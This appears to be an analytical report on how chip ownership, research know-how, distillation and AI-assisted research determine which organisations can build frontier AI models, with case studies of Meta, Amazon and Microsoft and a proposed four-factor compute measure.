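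Suppose ten companies have a million chips each, but only three have a team that can run a large training job. If those three then receive different numbers of extra chips, the one with the most may well build the best model, and the one with the fewest the worst. A study of the three models would then find that compute explained nearly all the differences in quality. That finding would not help anyone pick the three companies out of the original ten, because all ten started with the same number of chips.

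The ability to train models is also a matter of degree. Hundreds of small groups have trained or adapted language models, as the 809 in the data show. Far fewer organisations have demonstrated the ability that matters here, which is to run a training job about as large as the leaders' and get comparable results from it.

Controlled experiments leave little doubt that more computation improves a model when everything else stays the same. But companies get more compute partly because their earlier models were good enough to attract customers and investors. Anthropic, for example, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Comparing today's companies therefore overstates the effect of compute, because it includes some of the effect of their know-how.

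This matters less for the leaders, who have both, than for anyone predicting what would happen if a new owner suddenly acquired as many chips as Anthropic uses. Anyone who relied on the correlation among existing developers would overestimate the newcomer.

### Developers with far fewer chips

Some developers have come close to the frontier with far less training computation than the leaders used. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of training computation and its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Kimi is the model family of Moonshot, a Chinese developer.

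| Model | Released | Training computation (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with about an eighty-sixth of the training computation, but that ratio exaggerates Moonshot's achievement because Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was inefficient for its size. GPT-5, a fairer comparison, scored slightly higher than Kimi K2.5 and used about 11 times as much computation, although Epoch AI marks its estimate of GPT-5's computation as speculative. Moonshot also had almost six more months of shared progress to draw on than OpenAI. At the rate Mertens and colleagues found, that would account for a little under a factor of two, leaving a roughly sixfold difference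 to explain.

Distillation may account for part of it. The term originally meant training a smaller model on the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to every possible next word. Outsiders usually see only the teacher's finished answers, so they train on many of those instead. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling a rival's model usually breaks the rival's terms of use.

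Distillation lets a developer skip some of the hardest parts of a recipe, because it can train a student model on worked solutions without having to discover how to make a model produce them. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens, to pass R1's reasoning skills to smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. A 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, against R1's 79.8%. But a 1.5-billion-parameter student scored only 28.9%, so the method can't make up for a student that is too small. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use.

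Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

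Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its own count for DeepSeek doesn't fit the agencies' stronger claim well. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, breaks down the February figures into over 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and only 150,000 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's models were about as good as those of the other two, so copying Claude can't explain much of their quality. DeepSeek may have drawn more on other American models, which the agencies say it also targeted. But SCSP acknowledges that Chinese developers have made real engineering gains and that benchmark results can't separate those gains from the effects of distillation.

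Distillation also requires some technical ability. The student model's developer has to build a good base model, run the training and, for the best results, add its own reinforcement learning. A chip owner without a team that can do this could not do much with 100 billion tokens of Claude's answers. Because distillation depends on access to a stronger model, it is much better for following than for leading, and the leaders can slow it down by withholding their best models.

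### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models provide the best public measure of how well developers with less compute keep up, because Chinese companies make most of the strongest ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies, for each major open-weight model, when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. Earlier gaps at release were 95 days for Kimi K3 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1. By this measure, Moonshot is a frontier developer in the sense used here.

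Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January, slightly more than in October 2025. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that they trail by six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The difference suggests that some open-weight models do well on public tests partly because their developers prepared for those tests. These measures all leave out anything the leading laboratories have built but not released.

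As a rough calculation, suppose the leaders' compute grows fourfold a year and shared progress makes compute go 3.5 times further each year, about the rate in Mertens and colleagues' data. The leaders' effective compute then grows 14-fold a year, and a developer with a tenth of their compute and the same methods should be about ten months behind. A four-month gap would mean that the follower gets roughly four times as much from its compute as the leaders do, by distillation or otherwise, which is close to Epoch AI's guess. A nine-month gap, as on the private tests, would mean an advantage of about 1.4 times. How far followers seem to have overcome their shortage of compute therefore depends a good deal on which tests one trusts.

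On either reading, a tenfold shortage of compute sets a capable developer back by months. An owner of compute without a capable team can fall further behind. American companies owned far more chips than Chinese ones, yet until October 2026 more than 20 Chinese open-weight models were better than the best Western one, according to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026). Most of those American companies were not trying to lead in open-weight models, and some kept their best work closed. Amazon did release an open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December. Raschka found that at release it was the best American open-weight model, but 175 days behind the closed frontier and about three months behind Moonshot's model. Amazon may have used only a small share of its chips for Ergo, but it had vastly more of them than Moonshot did.

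## How a chip owner can acquire the missing ability, and how long it takes

A chip owner that cannot yet train a leading model can try to acquire the ability by hiring a team, buying a company, licensing a finished model, starting from open weights and published methods, or giving research work to AI systems. Meta is an example of how fast this can happen when an owner has plenty of money and chips. It began rebuilding its AI group in June 2025, released a model in April 2026 that was a few months behind the best, and roughly caught up in October. Amazon and Microsoft, also among the largest chip owners, were mostly trying to build something else.

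### What an owner gets by each route

A chip owner can acquire know-how by hiring people who already have it. In *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI*, Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such hiring makes firms more productive. They identified about 2,000 of the most influential AI scientists, then traced some 22,000 of their former students and junior researchers in the United States to the firms that employed them. Firms that hired people from this group became 8–13% more productive, and the gain grew over time. An earlier study of AI recruitment in general had found no significant effect on productivity growth, so a few people trained at the frontier may matter more than many ordinary recruits.

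The data are preliminary, and firms that were already improving may have attracted the graduates more easily. The study also measures how much firms in many industries gain from AI, not whether they can train a leading model. But it suggests that a chip owner outside the technology industry can recruit such graduates, since the largest technology companies had not hired a disproportionate share of them.

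A company that buys another gets a team whose members already work together, along with their data and software. SpaceX released its first model trained with Cursor in July 2026, three months after it gave Cursor access to its chips. But SpaceX already had a laboratory able to use Cursor's help, and a buyer without one would have to build the rest of the organisation.

A chip owner can license a leading model and start selling it almost immediately. But its own staff learn little about training such a model, and it depends on the licensor for the next one.

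Open weights let a chip owner start from a model that someone else has trained. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters. Lambert thinks it is probably Muse Spark 1.2, Meta's best model in August, with extra safety training. If so, any owner with enough chips could download what Meta had taken fourteen months to reach. The licence allows internal research, but a company with revenue above $20 million a month needs a separate agreement to use the model in its products. The terms also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether an owner may train another model on those outputs.

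The download does not include most of the data, the training environments or the record of failed experiments, and these omissions probably matter more than the legal limits. An owner can learn a good deal by adapting the model, but still has to find out how to make a better one.

### Meta's restart

Meta had already trained Llama 3 405B in 2024, and by the end of 2025 it owned about 2.3 million H100e. But its next family of models, Llama 4, did badly. According to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026), the two versions released in April 2025, Maverick and Scout, scored 18 and 13 on the testing firm's index of overall ability. Meta also announced a much larger version, Behemoth, but did not release it.

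Meta's handling of the benchmark tests made the reception worse. Fortune (2026) recounted a year later that Meta had admitted using special unreleased versions of Llama 4 to obtain its scores. Critics also alleged that Meta had trained the models on test questions, but a former Meta AI executive denied this (Fortune, 2026). Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes the reaction to the Llama models in general as "middling".

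In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, a start-up that supplies training data. It also hired Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which was meant to catch up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web (2026). Meta made very large offers to individual researchers too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that month that these included signing bonuses of $100 million for some of his staff, though he was competing to keep them. The $14.3 billion is a poor guide to the price of know-how because it also bought Meta nearly half of a working business.

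Wang's team replaced Meta's training software, model designs and data preparation instead of trying to improve Llama. Fortune reported that the constant changes disoriented staff. Meta later assigned a second AI unit to work alongside the new division, preparing data to improve its models. Many observers saw this as a hedge to keep product work going while Wang pursued longer-term research.

The first result, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026. Artificial Analysis gave it 52 points and fourth place, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Maverick had scored 18, but the rise overstates Meta's own progress because Muse Spark is a reasoning model and Maverick was not. Muse Spark was also weaker at carrying out work on its own, scoring 1,427 on a test of realistic office tasks against 1,676 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta acknowledged gaps in programming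 and long tasks.

Meta then lost some ground. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 was a tier below the top models overall, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, and came sixth in blind comparisons judged by people. Artificial Analysis (2026) re-scored the original Muse Spark on a revised index in August and gave it 43 points, 18 fewer than the leader. Two further updates closed most of that gap. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) reported in September that Meta had reached the frontier, although the highest-scoring version was available only to Meta's partners.

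On 12 October Meta released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. In Meta's own tests, they beat OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in areas such as programming and memory. Independent testers had not yet confirmed this on the day of release (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*), but they later largely did. Artificial Analysis placed Muse Wonder Full second only to Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (Chen, 2026, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*). Vals, another testing firm, ranked Muse Wonder first in cybersecurity (Forlini, 2026, *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*). Lambert also put the two models behind only Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks.

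| Meta's model | Released | Months after June 2025 | Score | Standing at release | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 10 | 52 | Fourth | Artificial Analysis |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 14 | 54 | 7 points behind the leader | Artificial Analysis |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (preview) | September 2026 | 15 | 62 | 4 points behind the leader | Artificial Analysis |
| Muse Wonder Full | October 2026 | 16 | 56 | 2 points behind the leader | Chen |

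Artificial Analysis revised its index several times in 2026, so scores in different rows are not comparable, and a better model can have a lower score.

Muse Wonder is expensive to run. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) put its cost at $6.95 per test task, about 50 times that of Meta's small Muse Ember, which scored eight points lower. Meta also has to keep releasing models to hold its position, and would soon have fallen behind again if it had stopped after its success in September. On a later version of the index, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 37, below the median of 44 for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*.

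### How long it took, and what took the time

Meta needed ten months after the Scale AI deal to get close to the leaders and about sixteen to match most of them. Other starting points give slightly different figures. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) dates the start of the overhaul to fourteen months before October 2026, which would be August 2025, and Muse Wonder came eighteen months after Llama 4.

How close Muse Spark came in April depends on the test. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Meta's Muse Spark Scores 154 on Epoch AI's Index* reports that it scored 154 when the leading model had 158. This is a weak source that gets the launch date wrong, but the score is consistent with fourth place on the other index. According to Epoch AI, the top score on its index had risen to 169 by October. At that pace, a four-point gap is a lag of a little over two months. Meta was therefore probably a frontier developer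 again by April 2026, at least on broad tests. On long, unaided tasks, it did not get there until September or October.

Meta had plenty of chips throughout, so better methods must explain a good part of the recovery. Meta reports that its new methods matched Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the training computation. At the previous section's rate of shared progress, a developer that kept pace would have become 3.5 times as efficient at training in the year between the two models. Meta's gain was almost three times as large. For training, that extra gain had about the same effect as tripling its laboratory's compute from roughly one million H100e to three million, which is more than any developer was using in December 2025.

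That comparison probably overstates the new team's achievement. Meta itself measured the improvement, by extrapolating from small models, and used its own disappointing model as the baseline. A rebuilt laboratory would also have learned from the reasoning models that other developers had released in the meantime.

More compute seems to have mattered most in the later months. Meta trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a new data centre with about a gigawatt of capacity, roughly half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Meta credits a larger base model for Muse Wonder's better performance on unfamiliar tasks. Its planned capital spending for 2026 was $145 billion, about twice the previous year's. Meta first needed better methods to use its chips well, and then more chips to reach the frontier. Some of the sixteen months was therefore spent waiting for the new data centre, in addition to the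 time spent learning better methods.

Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a firm could buy absorptive capacity by hiring, and Meta's recovery is partial evidence against that view. New leaders and researchers improved Meta's results within a year, so they must have brought much of the crucial know-how with them. But Meta already had people who had run large training jobs, engineers who kept hundreds of thousands of chips working, and a business that could pay for mistakes. Under Cohen and Levinthal's theory, a firm with so much related knowledge should learn quickly.

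An owner without that background would probably take longer. xAI needed 28 months even with experienced founders, though it spent part of that time building its first data centre. Reflection AI, founded in 2024 by former DeepMind staff, did not announce its first model, Beam, until October 2026. In tests published by Amazon (2026), Beam passed 26% of a set of coding tasks, compared with 85% for Opus 5.5. Reflection had far less compute than xAI or Meta, so its slower progress may be due more to a shortage of chips than to a lack of skill.

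A wealthy owner that has chips but no experienced laboratory might need two to three years to become a frontier developer, which seems a reasonable guess. It rests on very few cases, all of them companies that could attract some of the best researchers in the world. A government or cloud company that couldn't attract such researchers might never become one. But published methods and AI tools are much better now than when xAI started, and both could shorten the time.

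### Amazon and Microsoft

Amazon has been making its own general-purpose models since at least December 2024, when it introduced the Nova family. It promoted Nova to business customers mainly as fast and cheap, and also sold them Anthropic's more capable Claude models. Because Amazon could earn money from selling Claude, it had less need than Meta to build the world's best model itself.

Its newest model, Ergo, has a similar purpose. Amazon presented it on 1 December 2026 as one of the fastest and cheapest models available, with open weights. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks, behind Opus 5.5 at 85% and GPT-6 Astra at 81%. It was ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model in the comparison, at 59%, and OpenAI's previous-generation GPT-5.5 at 55%.

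Ergo looks stronger on some public tests than on Amazon's private tasks. It scored 74% on DeepSWE, a public programming test, slightly above Opus 5.5. On Amazon's private set of very long tasks, it scored 21%, while Opus 5.5 scored 60% and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 73%. Amazon considers its private tasks more objective because it kept their data out of training. EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reports that an outside ranking of models on agent tasks placed Ergo fourth among open models and 32nd overall.

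These results show that Amazon can build a competitive open-weight model, but not whether it could build a leading one, because a company that wants a cheap, fast model will accept lower scores than one that wants the best. A fairer comparison with Meta would need a large Amazon model built without regard to running costs, and an estimate of the compute used to train it.

Microsoft had even less reason to compete, because its agreement with OpenAI let it use OpenAI's models. For some years, the agreement also barred Microsoft from independently pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most work. In August 2025, Microsoft introduced MAI-1-preview, a general-purpose language model it had trained from scratch on about 15,000 H100s, equal to about 3% of the number of Nvidia chips Omdia estimated it had bought in 2024. Microsoft intended the model for everyday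 questions in Copilot, its AI assistant. At launch, the model ranked 13th in public voting on answers.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement, giving Microsoft the right to pursue artificial general intelligence alone. The following month Microsoft formed a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Under the revised agreement, Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's models until 2032. It kept rights to the confidential methods behind them until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, whichever came first.

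Few chip owners have had such access to a leader's methods. If written methods are enough, Microsoft should reach the frontier soon after it commits the chips. If it commits them and still takes as long as Meta did, that would be good evidence that much of the know-how is tacit. MAI-1-preview isn't a good test of this, because Microsoft trained it under the old restrictions and on few chips.

### AI systems in place of researchers

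A chip owner may not need to hire many researchers if AI systems can do their work. The owner could run thousands of copies of an AI researcher on its own chips to develop the know-how it lacks. If this worked well enough, the difference between having compute and being able to build a leading model would mostly disappear.

Some evidence from 2026 points that way. According to figures Anthropic published in September, Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research (Linford 2026, *Anthropic opens its numbers as the checks take shape*). AI models are also improving fast at machine-learning work. On FrontierML, a public test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6 and the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 43, in results published by Amazon. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 17 and its successor, Opus 5.5, scored 58.

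Other evidence suggests that the models still lack the skills a novice would most need. Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, such as building data tools, writing short reports and designing research. Each model had its own workspace, one attempt, no human help and about as much background as a new employee would get. The best closed models did well at programming and data analysis, but no model reliably met Epoch's standards. The models fell short on open-ended work, including designing informative experiments and interpreting the results.

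Good laboratories differ from bad ones in large part because they choose better experiments. In the previous section's example, a team that succeeded once in forty experiments instead of once in ten needed 3.7 times the compute. An AI system that writes flawless code for badly chosen experiments would let the team run them sooner but would not improve that success rate. Epoch AI's tasks came from a research institute, however, and none involved training a large model. One attempt without help is also a stricter test than most employees face.

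The two sets of findings are compatible, because Anthropic has experienced researchers who can set Claude's goals and notice its mistakes. Suppose AI takes over a share *a* of all research work, and people must do the rest. A given staff can then complete 1/(1 − *a*) times as much research. If *a* is 26%, the factor is 1.35, and if *a* is 80%, it is 5. (Claude's leading 26% of the research is not quite the same as doing 26% of the work, so the first figure is only illustrative.)

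If AI automates the same share *a* of the work for everyone, a laboratory with 300 good researchers still does three times as much research as one with 100. But a competent large training run needs fewer people. If it took 200 people without AI, it would take 148 with 26% of the work automated and 40 with 80% automated. Partial automation would therefore let more owners train large models without doing much to help them overtake the leaders. The number of skilled staff stops mattering only when AI can do nearly all the work, including choosing experiments, and results could then depend almost entirely on compute.

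Leading developers may also automate a larger share of their work than others can, because they keep some of their strongest models for internal use. Models they intend to sell can reach ordinary customers late. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October, while Meta limited the best version of Muse Spark 1.3 to partners. These delays are short, and anyone who can pay may use many of the strongest released models. But leading developers generally forbid customers from using their models to develop competing ones. This rule would be hard to enforce against a customer that asked only for ordinary programming help, and easier to enforce against one that ran a whole research programme through their systems.

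Most chip owners can't run a closed model on their own hardware, because its developer doesn't give them the weights. They have to pay the developer or a cloud company to run it on other chips. Microsoft already runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for customers, so it would need only permission and spare capacity to use them for its own research. Most other owners would have to use open-weight models if they wanted to run a model on their own chips. The best open-weight model in Amazon's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 30 on FrontierML, about half of Opus 5.5's score. In Epoch AI's trial, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks.

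## Measuring what an actor can actually build

Ranking companies by the chips they own puts Oracle far above Anthropic. A better measure would count only the chips an actor uses for frontier research, whether owned or rented, and adjust for how well it uses them. Analysts can also ignore the chips and judge an actor by its models. Both approaches work worst for owners that have never tried to build a frontier model, because they have no track record to assess.

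### A four-factor measure

A simple measure multiplies four numbers:

effective research compute = N × s × u × e

N is the number of chips the actor controls, in H100e, and s is the share it gives to frontier research, including final training runs. Utilisation, u, is the fraction of those chips' peak speed that goes into useful computation. Compute efficiency, e, is how much performance the actor gets from that computation, relative to a reference developer whose e is 1. The result is the number of H100s the reference developer would need, running constantly at peak speed, to do equally good work.

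The two owners below are invented.

| | Owner A | Owner B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips (H100e) | 2,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Share for frontier research | 5% | 60% |
| Utilisation | 30% | 40% |
| Compute efficiency | 1 | 3 |
| Effective research compute (H100e) | 30,000 | 360,000 |

A has four times as many chips as B, but B scores twelve times as high. The share of chips given to research makes the most difference. If A gave 60% of its chips to research, as B does, it would also score 360,000.

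The utilisation figure has to be a share of the 8-bit peak speed, because the H100e is based on that speed. Using a share of the 16-bit peak would double the score.

Errors in the four factors also multiply. Suppose an analyst is 90% confident of knowing B's chips to within a factor of 1.2, its research share to within 1.6 (about how well Epoch AI knows DeepMind's share of Google's chips), its utilisation to within 1.5 and its efficiency to within 3. If the errors are independent, the 90% range for B's score is about 100,000 to 1.3 million. Knowing the exact chip count would barely narrow that range, while knowing B's exact efficiency would cut it to between 190,000 and 690,000. If the errors for A are equally large, the 90% range for B's lead is from twofold to about seventyfold. The measure can therefore distinguish actors that differ greatly, but it can't rank close competitors.

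### Where the product goes wrong

The four factors affect one another. If A moved 60% of its chips into research next month, its researchers would have twelve times as many to keep busy, and utilisation could fall. xAI's reported utilisation of 11% came after its fleet had grown several-fold. If A's utilisation halved, its score would be 180,000 instead of 360,000. Over a longer period, the extra chips might raise A's efficiency by allowing more experiments. Some ways of raising utilisation also lower efficiency.

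Efficiency measured on small models may not carry over to large ones. Mertens and colleagues estimated that developers with models ten times larger had efficiency factors 6.6 points lower, on a scale where small developers are at 1. The estimate was imprecise and not statistically significant, so it is only a reason for caution. If B measured its factor of 3 on small models but achieved only 1.5 on large ones, its score would also halve.

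An owner with no team able to carry out a large training run has an efficiency of zero for this purpose, so its score is zero however many chips it has. But analysts estimate efficiency from finished models, and such an owner has none. Filling the gap with an industry average of 1 would give it a respectable score that may be too high. It is better to report the chance that the owner can carry out a large run separately from the score it would have if it could. If A had a 20% chance, multiplying its score by that chance would give 6,000, although A's actual score would be either zero, which is more likely, or 30,000.

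### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Testing an actor's models avoids the need to estimate any of these factors. But a single benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*) into one scale.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central equation:

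expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which becomes its ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, or how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

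Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It can compare two models that have no tests in common, as long as other models' scores link their tests. It includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, since scores near the extremes provide little information.

The index's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the AI evaluator METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time.

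The ECI can summarise many tests in one number because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. Individual benchmarks' correlation with the ECI ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, so the index is a poor guide to some abilities. The leading model can also differ by subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

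Google DeepMind, one of the developers on the index, funded the paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some DeepMind researchers co-wrote the paper. Epoch AI keeps full rights to the index and publishes the code, so others can check the calculation.

### Scores by developer

The table shows seven developers' best scores in Epoch AI's data from May 2026. Epoch AI found that the top score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and the last column uses that rate to convert points into months.

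| Developer | Model | ECI | 90% range | Months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 | 2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 | 3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 | 4 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 | 7 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | 150.2 | 147.0–159.1 | 8 |
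| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 147.6–157.1 | 8 |

The ranges overlap a lot, but they all extend much further up than down. This suggests that much of the uncertainty is common to all the developers, and that their ranking is more certain than the overlap implies.

Ranking the first four developers by the compute they were using in December 2025 gives the same order. This supports the view that compute is the largest single factor, if "compute" means the compute a developer uses.

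By September 2026, developers' rankings no longer matched how much compute they used. That month, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked them on its own index in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Z.ai and Google. At the end of 2025, Google had been using more than twice as much compute as SpaceXAI and far more than Moonshot or Z.ai. It came seventh partly because it did not offer Gemini 4 to selected partners until the end of September.

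Developers rarely hold the lead for long. GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year from March 2023, but Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted only a little over three months. A developer's best position over a year is therefore a steadier guide to its ability than its position in any one month.

By November 2026 the top score had reached 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had that score, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. This is about 15 points above the leader in the table, twice the rise the trend would predict for that period. Some of the increase may come from recalculation, because Epoch AI re-estimates every score as new results arrive. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 to 169 between two of the institute's publications, equivalent to two or three months of progress at the usual rate.

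### Lag behind the best model

A lag in months is easier to interpret than a score, but analysts calculate it in two ways that can give considerably different results. They can look up when the leaders first reached the follower's score, or divide the gap in points by the rate at which the top score rises. For instance, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in early 2026. The gap was 8 points, which at 14 points a year would be nearly seven months. The top score rises in jumps when new models come out, so it seldom follows the average rate closely.

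The lag also depends on the test. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's time horizons and found that open-weight models trailed by about 4.4 months, so the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. In cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI treats this lag as preparation time because defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

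Some of the measured lag may come from how testers run the models. *How far behind are open models?* points out that testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies. If the host runs the model badly, the developer looks further behind than it is.

A lag measured by date also grows every day until the trailing developer releases something better, even if that developer hasn't become less capable. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew this way in November. An analyst can judge whether a developer is catching up by comparing its lag at successive releases.

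### What scores miss

Outside testers can usually score only released models. A developer that uses its best model only internally therefore looks weaker than it is, and outsiders can't tell by how much.

Developers can also train their models for the tests. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, in which case the ECI understates how far behind they are. Selective reporting is a smaller problem, because Epoch AI runs many of the current tests itself or takes the results from independent leaderboards. Its *Included benchmarks* shows that the scores it takes from developers come mostly from old tests such as HellaSwag and GSM8K, which can no longer separate the leading models.

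High scores do not guarantee useful work either. The two models at the top of the ECI were among those that fell short when Epoch AI tried models on its own tasks, as Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

A score also measures a model, while the analyst wants to know what its developer can build. Two developers may have equally good models, but if one relied on distilling a rival's model and then lost access to it, their next models might differ greatly.

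An actor that has not tried to build a model has no score. Oracle is absent from these rankings, as is any government that has bought chips but trained nothing. Analysts should treat a missing score as unknown rather than zero, since a zero would imply that the actor could not build a model if it tried.

### Shown, present and one-year capability

Many disagreements about what an actor "can" build come from mixing up three different questions.

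Shown capability is what the actor has already built, as far as others have been able to test it. It is usually a minimum estimate of what the actor can build, because most developers have something better in progress. But an actor can lose an ability it has shown. xAI trained a leading model in 2025, and by the following March most of its co-founders had left.

Present capability is the best model the actor could train if it started now, with the people, methods and chips it already controls. The four-factor measure is meant to estimate this. Present capability is probably a little ahead of shown capability for an active developer, but it could be far ahead for a company that has kept its researchers on small, cheap models.

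One-year capability is what an actor could train after a year of serious effort, during which it could hire, buy companies, install more chips and move existing ones to research. In June 2025, Meta's released models were well behind the best, but ten months later Meta came close to the frontier. A June 2025 list of capable actors based only on what they had shown by then would have left Meta out.

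Suppose A, one of the invented owners, has rented out 70% of its chips on long contracts, so it can use at most 30% of them for research within the year. It hires a good team, which raises its efficiency to 2 and keeps utilisation at 30%. A's score becomes 2,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 2 = 360,000, the same as B's today. Meanwhile, B doubles its chips and improves its efficiency by half, to 4.5, which raises its score to 1,080,000. A's score has gone from a twelfth of B's to a third.

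Whether A's progress matters depends on the purpose of the estimate. An investor asking whether A can compete should compare A with what B will be able to do in a year. Someone worried about a particular dangerous ability should ask whether A could reach a fixed level of that ability. A could soon do roughly what B can do now.

### Signs of capability and who can collect them

| Capability | Observable signs | Who can collect them | Reliability |
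|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | Test results, especially on private questions | Testing firms, research institutes, government testers | High for the model, lower for what its developer could do without copying |
| Present | Power use, chips, staff who have run large training jobs, internal records of chip use | Analysts for the first three, auditors for the last | Fairly good for total compute, poor for research share and utilisation without an audit |
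| After one year | Hiring, acquisitions, spending plans, chip orders, end dates of rental contracts | Investors, journalists, analysts | Fairly good for money and chips, poor for whether the effort will succeed |

Large data centres are hard to hide, and Epoch AI tracks their power capacity and construction progress through satellite images and building permits. But converting power into compute requires knowing which chips are inside. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute per megawatt rose from about 515 H100e at the end of 2023 to about 917 two years later, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. Applying the 2023 rate to OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 would have given fewer than a million H100e instead of 1.74 million. Power use also doesn't show who is renting the chips or what they are running. From outside, a data centre ranking advertisements may look the same as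 one training a language model.

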